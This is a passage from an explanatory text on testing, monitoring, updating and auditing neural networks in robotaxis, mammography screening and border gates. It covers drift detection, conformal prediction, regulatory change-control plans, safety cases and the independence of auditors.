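A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat a dangerous mistake. In 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that the company recalled 3,067 vehicles, which for robotaxis usually means a software update. Waymo said it had finished installing the update by 17 November 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after that date. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the update had worked.

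Waymo mentioned no collisions with these school buses in its recall filing, so the incidents did not affect its crash rate, although a car could have hit a child stepping out from in front of a bus. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

Waymo's cars also mishandled roadworks. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Cars drove into active construction zones, and one tried to overtake police officers who were slowing the traffic. California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country and recalled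 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. In late November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury. The published crash comparison would not have counted them even if they had, because it covers only surface streets. If it had included freeways and one in ten of these incidents had injured someone, they would have added only about one injury crash to the 14 or so expected in those weeks at Waymo's usual rate.

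Rare faults deserve special attention because every car in the fleet runs much the same software. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a fault that makes a car misread a barrier can recur across the fleet at every similar barrier until the developer fixes it. Auditors should therefore also look for errors that didn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane, and group them by cause.

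### New cities and new software

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers on surface streets in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The overall reduction of 82% is an average over those miles and the software versions that drove them. The reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so the average does not predict the result in another city.

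Some new places will differ much more. None of the cities in the record gets much snow, but Denver does, and in July 2026 Waymo was preparing for driverless operation there. It also plans to enter London, where people drive on the left. Until the cars have driven in these places without an operator, the developer has to rely on scenarios, simulation and trips with a human operator on board, and on the assumptions these methods add.

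Waymo evaluates each new software version before release, then uses the road record to check whether that evaluation was sound. It pools the versions in that record because splitting the data would leave too few crashes for precise estimates. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect, but a large improvement in one version could hide a decline in the next. At recent mileage and Waymo's usual crash rate, a version used by the whole fleet for eight weeks would have about 20 injury crashes. Waymo would quickly notice if a new version had 40, but 25 could plausibly be due to chance.

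Waymo's results are also not reliable evidence about other companies. Operators must report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable crash rates for most fleets. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says that the present data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

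## Monitoring and updates after release

A guarantee given at release applies to one version of a network and one population of inputs, and both change. Hospitals replace scanners, cities rebuild junctions, travellers age and developers retrain the network.

Even a small change to imaging equipment can alter a network's results. Between 2016 and 2019, a Scottish breast screening service upgraded the software on four of its X-ray machines. When researchers later ran a commercial network on the stored mammograms, it flagged 8% to 13% of women per month in images taken before the upgrade and 24% to 39% in those taken after. The network was the same throughout, and the human readers' recall rate hardly changed.

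*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in live use. In 2023 the researchers ran a Google network at 12 London screening sites, using a threshold set on 2016 data, without letting its answers affect patients. The network would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The network's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so an auditor who checked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

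A guarantee should list the equipment and software versions it assumes, and that list can be long. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* reports at least nine software configurations from a single manufacturer in one mammography dataset.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check each input before anyone relies on the network's answer. It calculates how unfamiliar the input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and they use several kinds of score:

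- *Distance.* The network's inner layers turn a picture into a list of numbers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these lie from their averages in the training data, in standard deviations. If two uncorrelated numbers are 3 and 4 standard deviations away, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- *Energy.* For outputs f₁, f₂, … the energy is −ln(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + …). Outputs of 8, 1 and 0 give −8.0, while 2, 1 and 0 give −2.4. The second picture is more suspicious because no class has a high output.
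- *Reconstruction error.* A second network learns to compress and rebuild familiar pictures. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

These scores work much better on some pictures than on others. In *SABRE* (2026), the energy score reached an AUC of 97.7% on one set of nature photographs. In a harder test on tissue images, the best single detector reached 80.4%, and some detectors scored normal tissue as more unusual than the outliers. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures are normally distributed with the same spread, and 5% of familiar pictures raise a false alarm, a detector with an AUC of 97.7% misses about 12% of unfamiliar pictures, and one with an AUC of 80.4% misses about 67%.

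The best detector also depends on the network. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), replacing only the network changed which detector ranked first in 7 of 13 settings. A developer who retrains a network may therefore have to choose and test its detector again.

No detector can catch every kind of novelty. A detector that passes 95% of familiar pictures also passes any new population made up only of pictures like those. For example, when a hospital starts screening more women with dense breasts, each mammogram may look familiar even though the average error rate rises.

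*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that most detectors measure uncertainty about the label instead of whether the input comes from outside the training distribution, because they rely on a classifier trained only to tell familiar classes apart. Such a classifier can be uncertain about a borderline lump in an ordinary mammogram, yet confidently label an image that isn't a mammogram. An alarm about an uncertain case is still useful to a radiologist, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the input belongs to the application domain.

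It is also hard to tell from an alarm what caused it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar picture overlap heavily, so a border guard could not tell from the score whether the lens is dirty or the traveller is wearing a mask. Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to define the unfamiliar situations they expect and to test the detector on samples from each. The auditor then has a detection rate for each of those situations, but not for any that the developers failed to anticipate.

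### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer sets aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, a program calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right answer.
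3. The program sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the cutoff q. Here k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new input, the program reports every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose a hospital uses 19 cases and permits an error rate of 10%, so k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, the program reports every answer whose probability is at least 0.3. A mammogram rated 96% healthy and 4% cancer gets the single answer "healthy". One rated 65% healthy and 35% cancer gets both answers, and the hospital sends it to a radiologist.

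The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds for any network, though a bad one produces large sets that are of little use. It assumes only exchangeability, which means that the 19 old cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks, and in 18 of them it does not exceed the cutoff. Random samples from one population are exchangeable, but the guarantee would have lapsed without warning after the Scottish upgrade, because mammograms from before and after it are not exchangeable.

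The 90% is an average over new cases and over possible sets of 19 calibration cases. With one particular set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points. With 1,000 calibration cases, the typical difference is about one point.

An average can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. If 8 of 1,000 women have cancer, the prediction sets could omit the right answer for all 8 and still be correct for 99.2% of the women. If a fifth of scenes are at night, a pedestrian detector whose sets are right in every daytime scene but in only half of the night scenes is still right in 90% of scenes overall. Developers can calibrate separately for cancers or night scenes, which gives each group its own guarantee, but they need labelled cases from every group. Even then, the guarantee does not apply to an individual patient or scene.

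### Drift and missing labels

A drift test compares many recent inputs with older ones, so it can detect changes that can't be seen in any single picture. Schweighofer and colleagues use a network to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, then compare the old and new distributions of each number. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the share of old pictures and the share of new pictures below any one value. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures, a gap above about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. If the monitor tests 100 numbers, correcting for multiple testing raises this threshold to about 9 points. Even with the correction, a monitor that tests new pictures every week will raise two or three false alarms a year.

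Many real shifts are harmless, such as a change in the mix of patients when the network works well for every group. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore recommend checking the network on recent labelled data after an alarm. A drift test on inputs also can't detect a change in the correct answers, such as when a new traffic rule changes what a road marking means.

Measuring the error rate directly requires the right answers, which often arrive late. In a separate test on stored mammograms, Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up to find the cancers that screening had missed. Their London trial included only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 7 percentage points. The researchers also warn that drift would be hard to detect because results varied so much from week to week.

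After release, the correct labels for some cases never become available. An impostor who gets through a border gate will not report the false match, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian but does not hit her may leave no record of the error. Researchers have tried to predict accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets and found that they worked for some changes in the data, such as artificial image corruptions, but not for the full range of real changes.

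Having experts regularly label a random sample is more reliable. If they found no errors in 300 cases a month, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1%. But the sample would be too small to estimate the rate of missed cancers well, because only two or three of 300 screened women would have cancer. A border authority could create its own labels by sending staff through the gates with other people's passports.

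### Updates to medical networks

Retraining is the obvious response to drift, but the earlier test result no longer applies to the retrained network. A network can also lose old abilities as it learns from new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) therefore proposes testing an updated device on earlier datasets too.

An update can improve a model's average performance but make it worse for some patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a mammogram product on 117,709 examinations. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the new version raised 58 to the highest risk score and lowered 11 from it. Of the 200 interval cancers, it raised 23 to the highest score and lowered 24 from it. The new version also gave the highest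 score to about 5% more examinations, which adds work for a clinic that sends all of these to two radiologists.

In the United States, makers generally need a new FDA submission for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can authorise such changes in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

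- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, for each change and for all of them together.

The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these parts. If an update fails its criteria and the maker cannot fix the problem, it has to record the failure and keep the update off the market. The FDA also wants each update compared with both the original device and the latest version. If updates were compared only with the latest version, and each could lose two percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without failing any comparison.

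Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found one for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 among the 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. That would leave only 15 for the other two years, so the two counts probably used different criteria. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found reported updates for 101 of 416 devices, but reported retraining on new data for only six. For many medical networks, an outdated model may therefore be a bigger risk than a poorly tested new one.

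The EU's pending medical device reform would introduce similar plans, which the AI Act already allows. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that these plans cover only changes the maker can foresee when applying.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under an American plan. Fibresolve, a product that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease from scans, gained a second network that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for the maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers ruled out a loss of more than ten percentage points, as the plan required. That margin is generous, since a ten-point loss in sensitivity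 would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients with the disease.

### Reusing the test set

The first version had already been tested on the Fibresolve patients. Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison precise, but reusing the data becomes risky if developers also use it to choose between candidate updates. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) simulated this choice in five collections of tasks, mostly with tabular data rather than images. On separate data, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that had seemed to be improvements were no better than the old model. Among updates with apparent gains of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. A stricter rule accepted an update only if the lower bound of its gain, measured on data not used to choose the update, exceeded a fixed margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less.

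Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the overall risk of passing an inadequate version to 5% across a series of audits. In the first, the auditor tests every version at the full 5% level but stops after the first failure. In the second, the auditor divides the 5% in advance, for example into 2.5%, 1.5% and 1% for three versions. If the first version passes, the auditor tests the second at 2.5% + 1.5% = 4%. If the second then fails, the auditor tests the third at 1%. With either method, the auditor still needs fresh data once a developer has used earlier test results to design the next version.

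Repeating a clinical trial for every version would cost far more. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing patient data from a trial of the old version. This requires the old and new patients to be exchangeable, as in conformal prediction, and doctors to follow the network's advice to a similar extent in both trials.

### Over-the-air updates of cars

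A carmaker can replace the pedestrian detector in a whole fleet overnight. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU and many other countries, requires carmakers to have a certified process for managing software updates. They must check whether an update affects an approved function and, if it does, go back to the approval authority. The authority may require new track tests, but these cover only a few standard scenarios. If installation fails, the car must restore the old software or enter a safe state. In the United States, carmakers need no approval before an update.

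Developers usually replay recorded drives through the new software and compare its decisions with the old version's. This quickly reveals pedestrians that only the old version detected. But if the new version brakes earlier, the recorded traffic can't react, so developers need a simulator or a test track to find out what would happen next.

Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the damage from a serious fault, but it provides little evidence about rare crashes. If Waymo gave new software to 5% of its fleet for two weeks, those cars would drive about 400,000 miles and, at the usual rate, average 0.3 injury crashes. Even if the new version tripled that rate, they would probably have one injury crash or none. Developers therefore also have to compare more frequent events, such as hard braking and near misses.

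### What happens after an alarm

A monitor prevents harm only if someone or something can take over from the network. If the monitor flags 80% of the network's errors and the fallback corrects 90% of those, 28% of the errors remain.

| | Border gate | Mammogram reading | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | An officer checks the passport | Radiologists read without the network | The car slows down and stops where the risk is lowest |
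| Time available | Minutes | Hours or days | Often a second or two |
| Cost of a false alarm | A short delay | Extra reading, perhaps a later result | A stopped car in traffic |
| Main weakness | Most false matches raise no alarm | Too few radiologists | The stop may depend on the faulty sensors or software |

The border gate has the easiest fallback, but it still needs staff. If 10,000 travellers pass through in a day and the monitor flags 5% of them for a two-minute check, officers will spend about 17 hours on those checks.

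A hospital that relies on the network can lose the staff it would need to work without it. Kelly and colleagues calculated that using the network as the second reader would reduce total reading time by 32%. If a screening service cut its staff to match and then had to switch the network off because of drift, it would need 47% more reading time than its remaining staff could provide.

Driving allows the least time to respond and the fewest false alarms. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per picture would raise 108 false alarms an hour at 30 pictures a second. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but at 50 km/h it travels 14 metres in each second of waiting. Stopping can also cause harm. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after the impact, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. The stopping manoeuvre therefore needs its own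 scenario tests, including some in which a person is already under the car.

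## Audit catalogues and safety cases

After testing a pedestrian detector, an auditor may have proofs about 50 pictures, a miss rate measured on 3,000 others, a simulator report and several folders of documents. Auditors commonly use such evidence to reach a verdict in two ways. One is to check the system against a catalogue of criteria. The other is to look for flaws in a safety case, the developer's written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

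### The Fraunhofer and TÜV Austria catalogues

The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* is a catalogue of more than 160 pages by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Its users first analyse a system's risks under six headings: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They then set objectives, measurable where possible, and list what the developer has done at each stage of the life cycle to meet them. Finally, they argue that the objectives have been met and discuss any conflicts between them. For example, publishing all of a network's settings makes it more transparent but helps attackers.

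For a pedestrian detector, one risk is that it misses people at night. The objective could be a maximum miss rate after dark, the measures could include more night pictures in the training data, and the argument would rest on a test with fresh night pictures.

The auditor also has to decide where the system under audit ends. Under the catalogue, the AI application includes software that checks the detector's outputs for consistency, but not the software that plans the car's route. The catalogue doesn't cover how AI components interact, so a car with separate networks for camera and radar needs further analysis.

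The catalogue leaves most thresholds to its users. As a model for setting them, it cites a German recommendation for translation software, which uses a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a human translation. The minimum score is 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. Few other uses have agreed thresholds, so two auditors with the same catalogue could set different limits for the same detector. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026), a revised edition explains how the criteria relate to the requirements of the AI Act.

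TÜV Austria's catalogue has three pillars: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy (Schweighofer et al.). The statistical test on fresh data belongs to the functional requirements. The auditors also assess the development team's competence, how it collected its data and how it plans to monitor the system. If they averaged these results, good documentation could offset a high miss rate, so each essential criterion needs its own pass mark.

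TÜV Austria's joint venture with two research partners was offering certification under this scheme in September 2026, according to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026). *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (manage it) reports that Germany's TÜV organisations plan to start a joint programme in 2027. Companies will be able to choose among three modules, so buyers will need to check which ones a certificate covers.

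### A5 and assurance reports

In July 2026 the Federal Office for Information Security published a draft of A5, its AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, and invited comments until 31 August. No later version seems to have appeared by early December. According to usd, the first criteria form a baseline module for AI systems of any kind and any use. This module can require developers to set a maximum miss rate, but a single figure could hardly be right for both a mammogram network and a pedestrian detector.

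A5's audit method follows C5, the office's catalogue for cloud services, and ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor collects evidence and gives an opinion with either "reasonable" or "limited" assurance. Reasonable assurance is the higher level, but it is a professional judgement rather than a calculated probability such as 95%. In C5 audits, a type 1 report covers whether the provider's controls are suitably designed on a given date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

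The office already has an AI catalogue of this kind for cloud services. Its web page *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* says that an audit report does not necessarily mean a service's robustness, performance or data quality is good enough for a customer's purpose. Customers have to work that out from the report and bear the remaining risk. The office does not choose the auditors or review their reports, and it considers it an open question how far anyone can audit robustness and explainability. The provider analyses how much explainability its customers need, takes measures it considers suitable and documents the limitations. A hospital using such a service would therefore learn what the provider had decided, but might still find the explanations inadequate.

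Catalogues for one domain can be more specific. The Federal Office's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) suggests methods and tools for testing systems as well as for checking documents. The draft international standard *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (DIN, 2026) gives guidance on designing such assessment schemes. Its public enquiry ended on 3 November 2026.

### What documents can establish

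All these catalogues require auditors to read records, and each kind of record leaves something open.

| Record | What an auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Data records | Where the data came from, who labelled them, whether one patient's images are in both training and test sets | Whether the labels are right |
| Version records | Whether the installed network is the tested one | Whether that network is good enough |
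| Logs | Which version gave which answer, and how staff responded to alarms | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Risk file | Whether each listed hazard has a countermeasure and a test | Hazards that nobody listed |

A version record can identify a network by its cryptographic hash, a number, often 256 bits long, that a program calculates from the network's file. Changing a single weight will almost certainly change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash using current standard hash functions. If the hash in a border gate matches the one in the test report, an auditor can therefore be practically certain that the gate runs the tested network.

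Evidence about a process is usually weaker because auditors check only a sample of the records. Suppose an auditor picks 25 of the past year's software changes at random and finds that a second engineer approved each one. With 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than about 11% of all changes lacked approval, since 0.89^25 is about 5%. Someone could also have backdated the approvals, so the auditor should compare them with the automatic time stamps in the software archive. The best way to check test results is to rerun the test on the stored data.

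Even with a longer list of checks, auditors have to decide which ones matter. heise's *Data quality* reports that a Federal Office draft on training data contains 143 metrics and methods. If an auditor applied them all to a good data set, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a problem, about seven would do so. The auditor would then have to judge which of the flagged problems mattered for detecting pedestrians or tumours.

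Documents also go out of date. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that one-time, document-based audits cannot keep up with AI agents that write their own code. A network in a border gate changes far less often, but retraining it also invalidates its test report. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes CABCA, a method that turns legal requirements into measurable criteria and monitors them throughout a system's life. The method suits figures that software can calculate daily, such as the share of travellers a gate rejects, better than it suits a risk file, because a person has to judge whether the file's list of hazards is complete.

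### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the product. The developer divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and gives an argument for why the smaller claims together justify the main one.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), is the best-known guidance for learned components. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a template for the argument and a list of the evidence to produce.

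UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no maximum crash rate. Like the audit catalogues, it has long lists of topics that the developer has to consider. The developer also has to define indicators that would show, once the vehicle is in use, that a claim in the safety case is false.

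Suppose an automated shuttle drives at up to 30 km/h on one route, in daylight and dry weather. The developer claims that when a pedestrian steps out at least 20 metres ahead, the shuttle fails to stop in time in fewer than one encounter in 500. A short case could look like this:

| Step | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector finds the pedestrian within one second and the brakes work as specified, the shuttle stops in time | Travel before detection (8.3 m) plus stopping distance (11.1 m) is less than 20 m | Proof |
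| The brake controller orders full braking for every distance and speed that requires it | A run through every possible combination of its inputs | Proof |
| The detector takes longer than one second in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 independent recorded encounters without a failure | Testing |
| The brakes fall short of their specification in fewer than 1 in 1,000 stops | 3,000 track stops without a failure, with full and empty shuttles | Testing |
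| The recorded encounters are typical of the route | A sampling plan, reviewed by traffic experts | Judgement |
| The list of ways to fail is complete | A hazard analysis by several specialists | Judgement |
| One failure in 500 is acceptable | A decision by the transport authority | Judgement |

The stopping distance assumes that braking begins half a second after detection and slows the shuttle by 5 metres per second every second. The two limits of 1 in 1,000 add up to the permitted 1 in 500.

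Under AMLAS, the developer describes the route and the detector's role in the scope stage and sets the one-second limit in the requirements stage. The 3,000 encounters are part of the verification stage. Under UL 4600, the developer could use the share of slow detections as an indicator and revise the safety case if that share rose above 1 in 1,000.

The proofs are the most certain steps in the argument, but they cover the part of the problem that was already least in doubt. The argument could easily fail in the fifth row, for example if the developer recorded all the encounters in summer and the detector has trouble recognising people in dark winter coats.

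### SMIRK and other published cases

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector, published together with the software. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, one network checks the camera image for a pedestrian and a second checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if both checks are positive.

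This design reduces needless braking but can make the car miss more pedestrians. If each network independently rejected 5% of real pedestrians, the car would fail to brake for almost 10% of them.

Following AMLAS, the team set numerical requirements for the detector. It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of all sequences of five consecutive pictures, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one picture. The sequence rule is stricter. If a detector missed 7% of pedestrians independently in each picture, the probability of two or more misses in five pictures would be

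1 − 0.93^5 − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93^4 ≈ 4.2%,

which is more than four times the permitted 1%. To pass, it would need a miss rate of about 3.3%. The rule also catches a detector that overlooks one pedestrian in 14 from start to finish, because about 7% of its sequences would fail.

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small, covering only a simulated rural road in clear daylight. The team wanted to show how to write a complete safety case, so the results are not evidence that the detector would work on a real street.

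Commercial developers publish much less. Aurora, which began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, has published the structure of its safety case but not most of the evidence. Outsiders can therefore see what Aurora set out to show but can't check whether it succeeded.

### Confirmation bias and structured doubt

In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recently completed safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and missed the danger that probably caused the fire. An independent adviser had approved their work without checking it properly.

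Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases have a general weakness because people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She wants them to look for ways it could be dangerous instead. Audit catalogues have a similar weakness when an auditor ticks off a hazard analysis just because it exists and is signed.

*Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) makes doubts part of the safety case. For each step of the argument, the developer lists reasons it might be wrong and looks for evidence that rules them out. For the shuttle, the 3,000 encounters might include the same commuters every morning, or the people who labelled the recordings might have seen the detector's output and copied its mistakes. Any doubt the developer can't rule out stays in the published argument. This makes it harder to hide a known weakness, but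 the argument still omits doubts that nobody thought of. Reviewers from outside the project are more likely to think of new ones, provided they have time to read the evidence.

### Calculating confidence in the whole case

Doubts about separate steps add up. Suppose an auditor is 95% confident in each of the shuttle's two tested steps, 90% confident that the encounters are typical, and certain of everything else. The total doubt can be as much as 5 + 5 + 10 = 20%, which could leave only 80% confidence in the main claim. In a case with ten steps at 95% each, confidence could be as low as 50%.

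Even a little doubt matters when the claimed failure rate is very low. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers the worst case. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, there could still be a 1% chance that it always fails. The probability that the next use fails could therefore be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%.

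Test results can reduce this doubt. In conservative Bayesian inference, the auditor starts with a confidence θ, based on proofs and design reviews, that the failure rate is at most some very low value ε. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than the required limit p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The formula is conservative because it assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit the starting confidence. Under these beliefs, a good system has a failure rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate just above p, which makes the bad system as hard as possible to detect.

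Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 tests and ε is ten times lower. An auditor who starts out 50% confident that the failure rate is at most ε (θ = 50%) needs about 3,270 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the system meets the limit. At θ = 90%, about 830 are enough, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. Proofs and reviews that raise θ can therefore save a good deal of testing, but the most demanding targets remain out of reach. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, with ε again ten times lower, an auditor starting at θ = 90% would still need about 830 million hours without a failure.

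The result also depends heavily on θ, which is the auditor's judgement. An auditor who started at 95% would need no tests. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in a whole safety case and showed that they can give implausible results. A single confidence figure in an audit report is therefore of little use unless readers can see the judgements behind it and try other values.

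### Independence, access and agreement

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. In a survey for the TÜV association, whose members sell audits, 55% of respondents trusted independent organisations to test AI reliably and only 6% trusted the makers, according to *manage it*. Public trust is not evidence that the auditors' reports are accurate.

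The best evidence about paid auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so random assignment alone might achieve less. Measurements of a neural network would be easy to repeat, because a second laboratory can run it on the same images.

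Even an honest auditor can miss problems without enough access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need the weights, training data and documentation as well as the ability to query the model. But companies fear exposing trade secrets, and hospitals have to protect their patients' images. A common compromise is to give auditors more access to riskier products. For a low-risk product, they might receive documents and submit their own test pictures. For a driverless car, they could examine the weights on the maker's premises, using a computer from which they can't copy files. If a company refuses the access needed to check a claim, the auditor should leave that claim out of the certificate.

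No well-known study has given the same neural network to several audit teams and compared their verdicts, so we don't know how much a certificate depends on who issued it. Such a study would have to correct for agreement by chance. If two auditors each pass 90% of products at random, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Auditors who agree on 90% have therefore achieved only 44% of the possible improvement over chance ((90 − 82) / (100 − 82)). A useful study would also include networks with known faults, because auditors can agree and all be wrong.
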